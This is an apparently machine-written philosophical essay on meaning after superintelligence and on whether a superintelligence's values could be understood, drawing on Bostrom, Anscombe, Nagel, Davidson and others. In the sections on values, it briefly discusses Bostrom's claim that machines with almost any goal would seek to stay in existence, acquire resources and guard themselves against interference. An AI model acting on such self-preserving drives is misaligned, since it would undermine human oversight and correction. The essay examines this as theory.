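# Human meaning and purpose after superintelligence, and whether its values would be intelligible to us

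## Superintelligence, values, meaning and purpose: the terms of the question

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every kind of thinking. Much of the writing about it concerns whether it would be dangerous. Even a harmless one would raise two further questions: whether people could understand what it values, and what would give human lives meaning once a machine could do nearly everything better than people can. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers who write on these questions use "value", "meaning" and "purpose" in different ways, so it helps to define these words before discussing the arguments.

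### Superintelligence and what it might value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind include being wise and getting on with people as well as doing original science. His definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Although these can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

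The breadth of the definition separates superintelligence from machines that already beat people at one thing. *AI as IA* (2025) calls Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, a narrow superintelligence. AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, is a slightly less narrow one. A full superintelligence would be like a single acquaintance whom you would rather consult than the best cardiologist about your heart, the best lawyer about your will and your oldest friend about a quarrel with your sister.

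Asking what a superintelligence values means asking what it wants, and people want things in two ways. An instrumental value is something an agent wants as a means to something else, while a final value is something it wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the tax return as an example of an instrumental value. People do not normally have a drive to fill in the form, but filing it averts trouble that would get in the way of other things they care about. A child is the ordinary example of a final value. Bostrom adds that a person may decide to have a child without much liking children, and may predict that they will come to value this one for its own sake. So final values can change, and a person can foresee having one before they have it.

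The distinction matters because instrumental values are easier to guess than final ones. Bostrom argues that many different final goals would give a machine reason to seek the same means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. An observer could therefore predict some of its intermediate aims while knowing almost nothing about its final ones, much as we might know that a stranger wants money but not what for. A final goal can also be easy to state but hard to see as worthwhile, as with Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

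### Meaning, happiness and purpose

"The meaning of life" can refer to whether the human species as a whole has a point, or to meaning in a particular person's life. Most philosophers who write on the subject now work on the second question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), most of them treat meaning in life as something valuable for its own sake that comes in degrees and differs from both happiness and moral goodness. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated the difference between meaning and happiness by imagining an "experience machine" that would feed a person pleasant experiences for as long as they liked. A life inside it could be happy, but very few people consider it a candidate for a meaningful one. The usual examples of meaning are love and friendship, discovery and wisdom, and creative work, but philosophers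 disagree about what these have in common.

Psychologists have looked for the same gap in surveys. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) questioned 397 American adults and let them decide what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. The two were closely correlated (0.63 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match). The researchers then looked at what predicted each one with the other held constant. Among parents, time spent looking after children was linked to a more meaningful life (0.21) but had no reliable link to happiness (−0.06). Finding life easy was linked to happiness (0.35) but not to meaning. The same was true of good health and being able to afford what one needs.

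Ease, health and money are the goods that very capable machines could most plausibly supply. Judging by these figures, these goods would do more for happiness than for meaning. The evidence is modest, because the researchers ran many correlations and call their results tentative, and a survey of this kind cannot show what causes what. Their respondents also lived in a society that still needed most of them to work.

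Purpose is narrower than meaning. It is an aim that organises a person's activity, whether that person chose it or someone else set it. A clerk with two hundred forms to process by Friday has a purpose but may find no meaning in it. Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever, also has a clear task, yet he is philosophers' stock example of a meaningless life. An afternoon spent sitting with a dying parent, by contrast, may have a great deal of meaning and no aim.

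Psychologists usually treat purpose as one part of meaning. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* (Anoschin, Zimmermann and Remmers, 2025) describes a tentative consensus on three parts: purpose, significance (the sense that one's life matters) and coherence (the sense that its events fit together). The translated questionnaire has one statement for each: "I have something I want to accomplish in my life", "I will be remembered" and "I can make connections between events in my past and present". In practice the parts are hard to separate. On one such scale, the correlations between them often exceed 0.70. In another team's work, only the sense of mattering consistently predicted how meaningful people found their lives overall. If that result holds up, losing one's aims may hurt less than losing the sense that one's life matters.

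One especially vulnerable source of that feeling is anthropocentric meaning, which depends on humans being central, highest or needed in the order of things. Taking comfort in the thought that nothing else on Earth can write a poem is an example, but taking comfort in reading poems to a grandchild is not, since a machine poet would leave the reading as it was. *The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) raises the question of whether humans are a transitional stage whose purpose was to build their successors, if machines come to do science, music and art better than people. It answers that billions of years of evolution have given humans capabilities that nothing else has. This reply is itself anthropocentric because it defends human worth by finding a role that only humans can fill, so it holds only as long as no machine can fill that role.

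### Being surpassed, being unneeded and not understanding

Writers on this subject often treat three different changes as one. A person is surpassed when something else does a task better, and unneeded when nothing depends on their doing it. A person fails to understand when they cannot follow what is done, or why. Any one of these can happen to a hospital doctor without the other two.

Suppose a program reads chest scans more accurately than a doctor does, and marks the shadow that decided each case so that she can check it. The hospital still relies on her to examine patients, choose treatments and break bad news. The program has surpassed her at reading scans, but she is needed and she understands what it did. Suppose instead that a vaccine wipes out the one disease she specialises in. Nobody has outdone her and she knows how the vaccine works, but no patient needs her skill any more.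 Or suppose the hospital buys a program that scores each patient's risk no more accurately than she does and gives no reasons. The ward depends on her as much as before, but she cannot tell why the program scores one patient high and another low.

These distinctions separate the worries people voice about AI and meaning. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that once humanity had solved the problem of scarcity it would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". He was worried about people being unneeded, and his worry would apply equally to a society that grew rich without intelligent machines. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Keynes and asks what is left for humanity if machines outperform people at all tasks, which is a worry about being surpassed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the name "ikigai risks", from a Japanese word for a life's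 purpose, for futures in which people are safe and comfortable but adrift because AI is more capable at every meaningful activity. It attributes the loss of purpose to being surpassed alone, which needs an argument, since most people who play the piano or grow tomatoes do so knowing that others do it better.

Being unneeded also means more than losing a job. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) separates the loss of employment from the loss of reasons to strive, and remarks that leisure does not guarantee a meaningful life "but neither does economic necessity". A retired person no longer has a job but may still have reasons to strive. In the extreme case, which Bostrom (2024) calls the post-instrumental condition in *Deep Utopia*, human effort is not needed for any practical purpose.

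Only one of the three changes follows from the definition of superintelligence: such a mind would surpass people in almost every field. Whether it would also make them unneeded depends on further facts. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, wrote that it would be the last invention humans would ever need to make, since it would be much better at inventing than they are. That conclusion assumes that the machine is available and affordable, and that people let it do the work. Those assumptions may well hold for inventing but fail for, say, bringing up one's own children, where part of what the child needs is the parent.

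The definition of superintelligence also doesn't settle whether people could understand one. In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (2026), the writer David Chapman recalls the novelist Vernor Vinge's image of "an opaque wall across the future" and says that, by definition, people cannot imagine what a superintelligence might do. The definition doesn't imply this. A good physics teacher is far better at physics than her pupils and can still explain to them what she is doing. Bostrom (2012) grants that such a mind might be so complex that it is partly opaque to human analysis, but he also lists ways of predicting its behaviour, such as knowing what goals its designers succeeded in giving it. He thinks nobody could count on predicting the particular route it would take. Chapman's other observation seems sounder. He says the world may become incomprehensible while the people in it, if they survive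 and remain human, stay much as they are.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

These distinctions now matter in practice because some of the change has already happened. By the autumn of 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written that October, observed that writing, programming, research and professional judgement were increasingly open to automation. People often care about doing this work. Figures from 2013 had suggested that the easiest jobs to automate were the less satisfying and less meaningful ones. That pattern had disappeared in figures from 2023, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, which names teachers, therapists and senior executives among those now exposed. Exposure means that a machine could do some of a job's tasks, not that the job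 no longer needs a person.

None of this amounts to superintelligence, and some researchers do not assume that it will lead there. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (10 November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They reject the idea that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will set the pace. They take seriously the claim that AI will automate AI research, but think it needs testing. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out an alternative to viewing AI as a potential superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment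 Institute, April 2025). If they are right, AI may surpass people in many fields long before it makes them unnecessary in most of them, and the second change may come slowly enough for institutions to shape it.

### How the two questions connect

The question about values and the question about meaning are connected if humans might find a place in a superintelligence's plans. A person could share its purposes, judge them or serve them, and each of these requires some understanding of them.

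Sharing a superintelligence's values requires the most understanding, because to adopt a value as one's own, and not merely go along with it, a person has to see what makes the thing worth wanting. Judging its values requires enough understanding to compare the machine's aims with one's own and say which are better, or at least whether they conflict. Serving them seems to require the least, since a courier can deliver a sealed letter. But a courier who doesn't know whether the letter is a pardon or a death warrant can't know whether the errand was worth running. Believers who find meaning in serving God's purposes have an answer to this, because they hold that God is perfectly good, but nobody is entitled to assume that about a machine.

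The dependence is only partial. The parents in the survey found meaning in looking after their children without needing to understand any greater mind's values, and a superintelligence with wholly unintelligible aims could leave that source of meaning intact if it did not interfere with their families. But some philosophers hold that asking about a life's meaning is the same as asking how that life makes sense within a wider frame. If they are right, and a machine's purposes come to supply much of that frame, people who could not understand those purposes would also lose some understanding of the meaning of their own lives.

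## Five senses in which another mind's values can be understood

A mother says she cannot understand why her son collects beer mats, but in three senses she understands his hobby very well. She knows he wants a mat from every brewery in Belgium, she can predict that he will come home from Ghent with his pockets full of them, and she has looked through the whole collection, which fits in two shoeboxes. In two other senses she does not understand it at all, because she cannot see why anyone would want such things and has no idea what it feels like to find a rare one.

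People could understand a superintelligence's values, or fail to, in five senses. Stating the goal means being able to say what would satisfy the agent. Predicting means being able to tell what the agent will do. Surveying the whole means holding all of a value in mind at once, which may be impossible even when each part is easy to follow. Seeing the point means grasping what makes a thing seem worth wanting to the agent. Knowing what it is like to care means knowing how the wanting feels to the agent.

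Understanding another mind's values in any of these senses is different from agreeing with them. A historian can see exactly what a feuding family gets out of revenge and still think revenge is wicked. People can also agree with values they barely understand, as when a small boy is certain that his grandfather's football club deserves to win everything.

### Stating, predicting and surveying

When people say what they want, they usually leave most of it unsaid. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, while someone who says it on a riverbank, rod in hand, wants to catch one. The philosopher James Lenman, who gives this example in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (2005), argues that listeners fill in the rest without effort because they know what people usually want. When a want is strange, that knowledge doesn't help, and the speaker has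 to describe the whole state of affairs.

A machine may share none of this background, so people would have to state its goal in full. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the whole region of space and time it could ever affect. The description needs to include that scope, because "it wants paperclips" would also be true of an office manager who wants only a few boxes.

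Even a full statement of a mind's values needs words for the things it describes. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) note that an AI system's goals may diverge from what people intended and still be describable in human terms. They separate this from the stronger possibility that a language model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Nobody could state a goal built from such distinctions, even if it were short in the machine's own terms.

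Being able to state a mind's goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting its behaviour. Garry Kasparov knew that Deep Blue was playing for checkmate, but he could not predict its next move from that. A dog's owner can predict that it will run to the door at six o'clock without knowing whether it wants the walk, the company or the smells.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict a superintelligence. The first is to know the goal its designers gave it. The second applies if engineers copied a human brain into software. The copy might inherit that person's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later enhancements could corrupt them. If neither method is available, an observer can still expect the superintelligence to pursue the means that serve almost any goal. This third method works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a more intelligent agent is more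 likely to recognise what would serve its goals. As a mind became more intelligent, its general behaviour could therefore become easier to predict even as its detailed plans became harder to follow.

Whether a person can survey a value, meaning hold all of it in mind, depends on its size. A system might value keeping its promises, with a billion exceptions. Each exception gives a situation and what to do in it, as clearly as "if the person you promised has died, ask the heirs". Someone who read one exception a second for eight hours a day would finish in 95 years, but would still not know how the exceptions combine when a case falls under two of them. There are about 500 million billion pairs, and checking one a second without a break would take 16 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. A team could divide up the reading, and a search program could find the exceptions that bear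 on a given case, but no one person would have the whole value in mind. Mathematicians have the same trouble with machine proofs that are valid at every step but too long for anyone to read through.

An agent might not keep such a list for long. Bostrom points out that it has a reason to discard any part of its values that takes a lot of resources to store and will hardly ever make a difference. That reason would be weakest for a machine with plenty of cheap memory, so the most capable systems are also the ones best able to keep values too large for people to survey. People may not be able to survey their own values either. They often seem content to let their final values drift, and Bostrom suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what those values are.

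### Seeing the point: the saucer of mud and the radios

The standard illustration of seeing the point comes from G. E. M. Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). Anscombe asks the reader to imagine someone who says "I want a saucer of mud", or a twig of mountain ash, and insists that he does not want it for anything. *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (Yao 2019) explains that a listener who takes this seriously can look for what philosophers, following Anscombe, call a desirability characterisation, a description of the thing that shows what the person finds good about it. Perhaps he wants the twig so that he can pretend to be a witch. If the listener finds no such description, the listener has to conclude that the man is, in Anscombe's phrase, "a babbling loon".

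A person can be wrong about the thing they want. *On Desiring the Desirable* (published online 2009) quotes Anscombe's condition that the good a person sees in a thing, "perhaps falsely", must really be one of the many forms of good. Suppose the man wants the mud to relieve his rheumatism, which it will not do. Relief from pain is a real good, so we can understand why he wants the mud, even though we think he is mistaken about what it will do.

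The philosopher Warren Quinn went further in 1993 and described a motive with no point at all. He imagined being in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, though he does not want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that this is not a reflex. The man will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. We can therefore state his goal, survey it at a glance and predict much of what he will do. But as Boswell (2018) puts it in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, he conspicuously lacks any idea of what turning on the radios is meant to accomplish.

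The boy sees something in beer mats that his mother misses, but the man with the radios sees nothing in them. An onlooker who can't see the point of a machine's goal can't tell from that alone whether they are missing something, as the mother is, or there is nothing to miss.

Asking the machine about its values might not make them intelligible. Boswell discusses a real man, Dave, who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming and thought he should kneel in front of it. This seemed to make perfect sense to him, so he knelt. The car stopped just short of him, and the driver demanded an explanation, but Dave had none, and he still had none some 25 years later. For Boswell, the case supports the philosopher Kieran Setiya's objection that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible, since Dave thought he should kneel but had no idea what for. Boswell's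 answer is that an agent has to see some specific form of good in what it does. If a machine reported only that paperclips are good, people would still need to know what is good about them to understand why it valued them.

### The reply that a brute want needs no point

Lenman thinks Anscombe conflated two different failures of understanding. We may be unable to tell what a person wants, or we may know what they want but be unable to imagine why anyone would want it. "I want a saucer of mud" fails in the first way only because it is too brief. If the speaker explains that he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know what he means, which is how we can conclude that he is odd. On this view, a person can have a brute want for something that has nothing to recommend it.

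The most widely held theory of desire supports the reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes it, to want something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Anscombe herself wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". By this standard, a paperclip maximiser wants paperclips in the same sense that a thirsty person wants tea.

Critics say the theory counts too many states as desires. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault. Nerves may then make him serve that way, though he does not want to double fault. Defenders can answer that a desire is a state whose function is to bring about its object, and the player's belief does not have that function. A machine that engineers built to make paperclips would pass this stricter test too.

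Other philosophers hold that to want something, one must see it as good. One difficulty is that rats seem to want to get away from cats, and it is doubtful that a rat represents anything as good. Smithies and Weiss argue instead that desire requires feeling. On their view, the man with the radios has neither a reason nor a desire to turn them on, because he does not feel attracted to doing so. They call a creature with motives like ours but no such feelings an "affective zombie". If they are right, a paperclip maximiser that felt nothing would have no desires for us to understand. We could at most predict its behaviour, which could still harm us.

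So the reply works for stating a mind's values and predicting its behaviour, since we can do both whether or not its goal has a point. It does not supply a point, and Lenman does not say that it does. He suggests that points come from having many desires that help to make sense of one another. An ordinary man, for example, turns on a radio because he enjoys music, would regret a life without pleasure, and knows that people tend not to like those who never have any fun. Lenman thinks a creature with a single desire, such as to keep eating plankton, would probably never form the idea of a reason. The paperclip maximiser may be closer to the plankton eater than its intelligence suggests, since everything else it wants is a means to paperclips. If so, people who see no point in its goal are not missing some deeper wisdom, because the machine does not see one either.

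Yao draws the limits differently, because people sometimes want what they do not think good at all, as when someone in a foul mood wants to smash a thing because it is precious. Yao concludes that human desire extends to whatever humans can find naturally attractive, and calls everything beyond that "adesirable". A machine's final value could easily be adesirable, but this would reflect the limits of human attraction and would not show that the machine reasons badly. Bostrom makes a similar point using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational, but Bostrom replies that such a man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Those skills are all Bostrom means by intelligence in his orthogonality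 thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final value.

### Knowing what it is like to care

The classic discussion of what another creature's experience is like concerns perception. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argues that people cannot work out from their own experience what a bat's is like. Most bats find their way by sonar, sending out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes. People can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouths and hanging upside down in an attic, but they would learn only what it would be like for a person to live that way, not what it is like for the bat. Studying the bat's brain does not provide this knowledge either, because facts about the bat's experience are tied to a point of view that the scientist does not share.

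Nagel allows that people can form a rough conception of what it is like to be a bat. We believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust, but we can't grasp the specific character of these feelings. He also thinks this kind of understanding comes in degrees. It is only partial even between two people, and someone who knew what it was like to detect nearby objects by clicking their tongue or tapping a cane, as some blind people do, might understand the bat a little better.

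Caring about something can also feel a particular way, and knowing how it feels is different from seeing the point of it. A woman who has never wanted children may see what her sister loves about hers without knowing what that love feels like. A smoker who quit years ago knows what a craving feels like but may be unable to name anything good about cigarettes.

A superintelligence may have no experiences for us to understand. Nagel remarks that we could ascribe the same functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. If a superintelligence also experiences nothing, people who cannot imagine how it feels to care about paperclips are not missing anything. If it does feel something, its experiences may be harder for us to imagine than a bat's, since bats are mammals and get hungry as we do.

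### Four minds compared

In Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel *Solaris*, an ocean covers almost an entire planet. Scientists have studied it for over a hundred years and catalogued the vast structures that form on its surface, but it has never answered their attempts at contact. Then visitors drawn from the scientists' memories begin to appear on the research station. The essay *Lem's, Tarkovsky's, and Soderbergh's Solaris* observes that Snow, one of the crew, believes he understands how the visitors come about but not why. The crew can make a few predictions, such as that visitors will arrive after their hosts have slept and will recover when hurt. Lem explained on his official website, Lem.pl, that he had wanted to portray a meeting with something that exists but that people cannot reduce to their own ideas and images.

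The table compares the ocean, the paperclip maximiser, the promise-keeper with a billion exceptions, and a human devoted to one cause, such as a saint who gives everything to the poor or a fanatic who kills for his nation.

| | Paperclip maximiser | Ocean in *Solaris* | Saint or fanatic | Billion exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | Yes, in one sentence | No, and it may not have one | Yes, roughly | Only by reciting the list |
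| Predicting | Its general aims, but not its route | A few regularities | Often | Case by case, with a search program |
| Surveying the whole | Yes | No | In outline | No |
| Seeing the point | No | No | Usually, even when we are appalled | Perhaps for single exceptions, not for the whole |
| Knowing what it is like to care | Unknown, and there may be nothing to know | Unknown | Partly | Unknown, and there may be nothing to know |

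The question "Could we understand its values?" has no single answer for any of these minds, except perhaps the ocean. The two machines present nearly opposite problems. The paperclip maximiser's goal is easy to state, but no one can see the point of it. The promise-keeper's exceptions may each make sense, but nobody can grasp them as a whole. Simplifying a machine's goal would help with the second problem but not the first.

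The paperclip maximiser's goal is also easy to state partly because Bostrom tells us what it is. Someone who met the machine without being told its goal would have to infer it from the machine's behaviour. For a long time, the machine might only build power stations and mines and guard itself against interference. Machines with many other goals would do the same, which makes a superintelligence easier to predict but would also make its final value harder to discover.

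### What each sense is needed for

We can predict what another mind will do without seeing the point of its values or knowing what it is like to have them. To keep out of a machine's way, a person needs to know its goal, or at least which resources it will seek, but need not understand why it pursues that goal.

Trusting takes more, because we trust others with situations that nobody has foreseen. The promise-keeper may have a harmful exception that no one has read. Suppose inspectors draw a million of its exceptions at random and find all of them harmless. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in a million are harmful, but the full list could still contain 3,000 harmful ones. We trust old friends without any such inspection, partly because we see what they find important about honesty and can work out how it applies to a new case. Seeing the point of a value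 can therefore replace an inspection that would take too long, but only if the same point underlies every part of the value.

Judging a machine's values can mean judging its aim or judging the machine itself. To decide whether the aim is acceptable, we mainly need to know what it is and what would follow from it. We can object to a universe full of paperclips without understanding why anything would want one. But Yao argues that we can direct attitudes such as praise and blame at an agent only if its motives are intelligible to us as desires. If so, people could strongly oppose a paperclip maximiser even though resenting it might make no more sense than resenting a flood.

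Joining in another mind's pursuits depends most on seeing their point. Without that, a person can serve a goal but not share it. The person doesn't need to know what the other mind's experience is like, since a moth collector and a bat can be after the same moth. A surgeon might one day be able to implant a desire for paperclips, but the patient would then be like Quinn's man with the radios, kept busy all day by an activity whose purpose he can't explain.

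## Whether any mind's values could be beyond human interpretation

The scientists in *Solaris* never find out whether the ocean has purposes they cannot understand or no purposes at all. According to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, nobody could have good grounds for concluding that it has purposes we cannot understand. He held that we can find beliefs and wants in another creature's behaviour only by assuming that it agrees with us about most things. If that assumption failed completely, we would have no reason to think the creature had a mind. If Davidson is right, we can interpret any superintelligence that we can recognise as one.

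### Davidson's argument

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that different peoples, or people and some other creature, might organise the world through concepts so different that nobody could translate between them.

1. To have a system of concepts is to have a language. If two minds had wholly different concepts, nobody could translate the language of one into the language of the other.
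2. To count a noise as speech, an observer has to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents himself as believing it, and means to.
3. The observer cannot tell what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean, and cannot tell what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes.
4. The only way to start is to assume that the speaker agrees with the observer about most things.
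5. If the assumption works, the observer can translate. If it fails everywhere, the observer has no evidence that the noises are speech.

Davidson illustrates the third step with an example. You and a friend are watching a ketch sail by, and she says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. She may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or she may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You have to decide at the same time what she believes and what she means. If her eyesight is good and her view is clear, you will probably conclude that she uses the word differently.

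What a mind wants is a third unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a poker game in which Alice has a full house and only four tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want his money and trust the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, because his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. These wants are opposites, but each explains her move when paired with the right belief. She could tell us which one she had, but only if we already understood her words.

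The principle of charity lets an interpreter start translating an unknown language by assuming that its speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. Suppose islanders agree to a certain sentence whenever it rains and reject it whenever it is dry. The interpreter takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. It could mean that the weather is dry, and the islanders could always be wrong about the weather, but an interpreter who took that possibility seriously could never begin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, the assumption that a speaker's beliefs mostly fit together, and correspondence, the assumption that they mostly fit the speaker's surroundings. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson writes, because we cannot find any mistakes until we have some translation.

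Davidson rejects the idea that an alien's beliefs could be mostly true even though nobody can translate them, because he thinks we have no grasp of truth, as applied to language, apart from translation. We know that the English sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To say the same kind of thing about a foreign sentence, we have to put a translation of it after "if and only if", and here we would have none. A go-between would not help. If a Saturnian whose language we could translate told us that he was translating Plutonian, which no human could follow, we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian correctly.

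Davidson thinks that if we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either, so he does not conclude that all speakers share one scheme. He also accepts that translation can fail in places, because the parts we can translate show us where the gap is.

Davidson's paper is mostly about belief and mentions wants only in passing, so what it shows about values is less clear. In later work he argued that interpreters have to find agreement in values as well, but this agreement need not extend to final values. A paperclip maximiser would know where the iron ore is and how hot a furnace gets, and it would want electricity, lorries and spare parts. That would give an interpreter plenty to start from, even one who never understood why paperclips were worth wanting. Davidson's argument therefore mainly supports two of the five senses in which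 people can understand values, stating and predicting.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

Armstrong and Mindermann study how a machine could learn what people want, and their theorem shows mathematically why an interpreter needs something like charity. They model a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

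Suppose Ann always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three combinations of planner and reward explain this.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Ann takes | What a kind host should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the highest reward | +1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | Tea | Coffee |
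| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

The anti-rational Ann loves coffee and always picks the drink she hates. In symbols, if −p is the planner that acts on any reward R as p would act on −R, then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel.

Watching Ann for longer will not show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit. If she pays extra for tea, the anti-rational Ann is paying extra for something she hates. If she says "I love tea", that is behaviour too, and the anti-rational planner can produce it. More generally, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function, if only by ignoring the reward.

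The uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to do Ann a favour. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which that choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. With Ann, the worst mistake loses 2 points, the gap between +1 and −1. A host who tosses a coin will lose 1 point on average, whichever drink she wants, and a host who knows only her behaviour cannot guarantee a smaller loss.

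### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, the anti-rational explanation is almost as simple as the rational one, because a programmer can turn one into the other by adding two minus signs. If the program for the rational explanation of a human life is a million characters long, the program for the anti-rational one may be only a few characters longer. A difference that small isn't meaningful, because it could be reversed in another programming language.

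The indifferent explanation is also very simple. Any explanation that fits must reproduce Ann's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The indifferent explanation is little more than that program.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation is much longer than the indifferent one, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's wants would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. But they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. Wants and biases do produce human behaviour, so the shortest program for that behaviour may well include them. Even then, the three explanations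 would be nearly equal in length, and the minus signs would still be a problem.

The same trick is less of a problem in physics. We could "explain" the universe by supposing that it began empty and obeys a single law that lists everything that ever happens, and one might object that this undermines physics too. But physicists can accept some rivals of this kind. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if another theory makes exactly the same predictions as general relativity, we can use either one. Ann's host has to choose between explanations, because those that predict the same behaviour call for different drinks.

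In practice, everyone who meets Ann concludes that she likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. People cannot have learned these from observation alone, since the theorem applies to people as well as machines. These assumptions closely resemble Davidson's principle of charity, applied to wants. If we assume that Ann mostly does what serves her own ends, we can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations.

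With a superintelligence, part of this assumption becomes safer, because we would call a machine superintelligent only if it were good at planning how to get what it wants. The part about what others are likely to want becomes much less safe. If a neighbour digs up her lawn at midnight, we think of a burst pipe or a lost ring, because we know what people care about. But when a machine does something equally odd, we cannot tell whether it has made a mistake, has an ordinary aim we have not thought of, or wants something no person has ever wanted.

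Examining a mind's internal workings may help us interpret its values. If Alice were a computer program, we could see whether it judged Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, and whether it stayed in when it expected to win or when it expected to lose. We could then tell whether it wanted the money or wanted Bob. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. An interpreter still has to work out what the program's internal states mean, which is the original problem with different evidence.

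### Nine-year-olds and Martians

A mind beyond our interpretation might exist even if we could never recognise it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot conceive of some things that the rest of us can. Similarly, there might be beings who can conceive of things that we never could. If one of Nagel's nine-year-olds argued that nothing is real unless a nine-year-old can think of it, they would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the same argument would be any sounder coming from us.

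Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, replies that this only explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us. Davidson knew that his view went against common sense, and Nagel does not address his reason for holding it, which is that we cannot separate truth from translation. Edward then shows that Davidson could accept Nagel's conclusion anyway. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The others explain that checkmate was coming in four moves. They use only words the child knows, such as "king" and "move", and show the moves on the board, but the child cannot follow. So a person's language may contain every word needed to state a truth that the person cannot grasp. Similarly, a superior being's thoughts might be translatable into English that we could not understand.

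A notebook would help the child up to a point. If the losing player has thirty legal replies each time, the game could go 27,000 ways (30 × 30 × 30) before the fourth move. Checking them all at a minute each would take 56 eight-hour days. The child would then know that the checkmate was unavoidable but might still not see what the players saw in a few seconds. A superintelligence's reasons for valuing something could be like this. We might confirm that each step follows and never understand why the whole thing seems worth pursuing.

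The philosopher Timothy Williamson made a sharper objection in 1987, which *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski 2006) sets out and tries to answer. Cats can probably think some simple thoughts, but they are physically unable to think about complex numbers. Williamson argued that creatures could evolve whose thoughts were as closed to us as ours are to cats. He imagined superintelligent Martians who speak fluent English and tell us that only their duller expressions have English equivalents. For Williamson, this leaves Davidson with two bad options. Either truth is limited to what humans can translate, and so depends on what humans happen to be able to do, or anyone who can speak can grasp every truth, and so is potentially omniscient.

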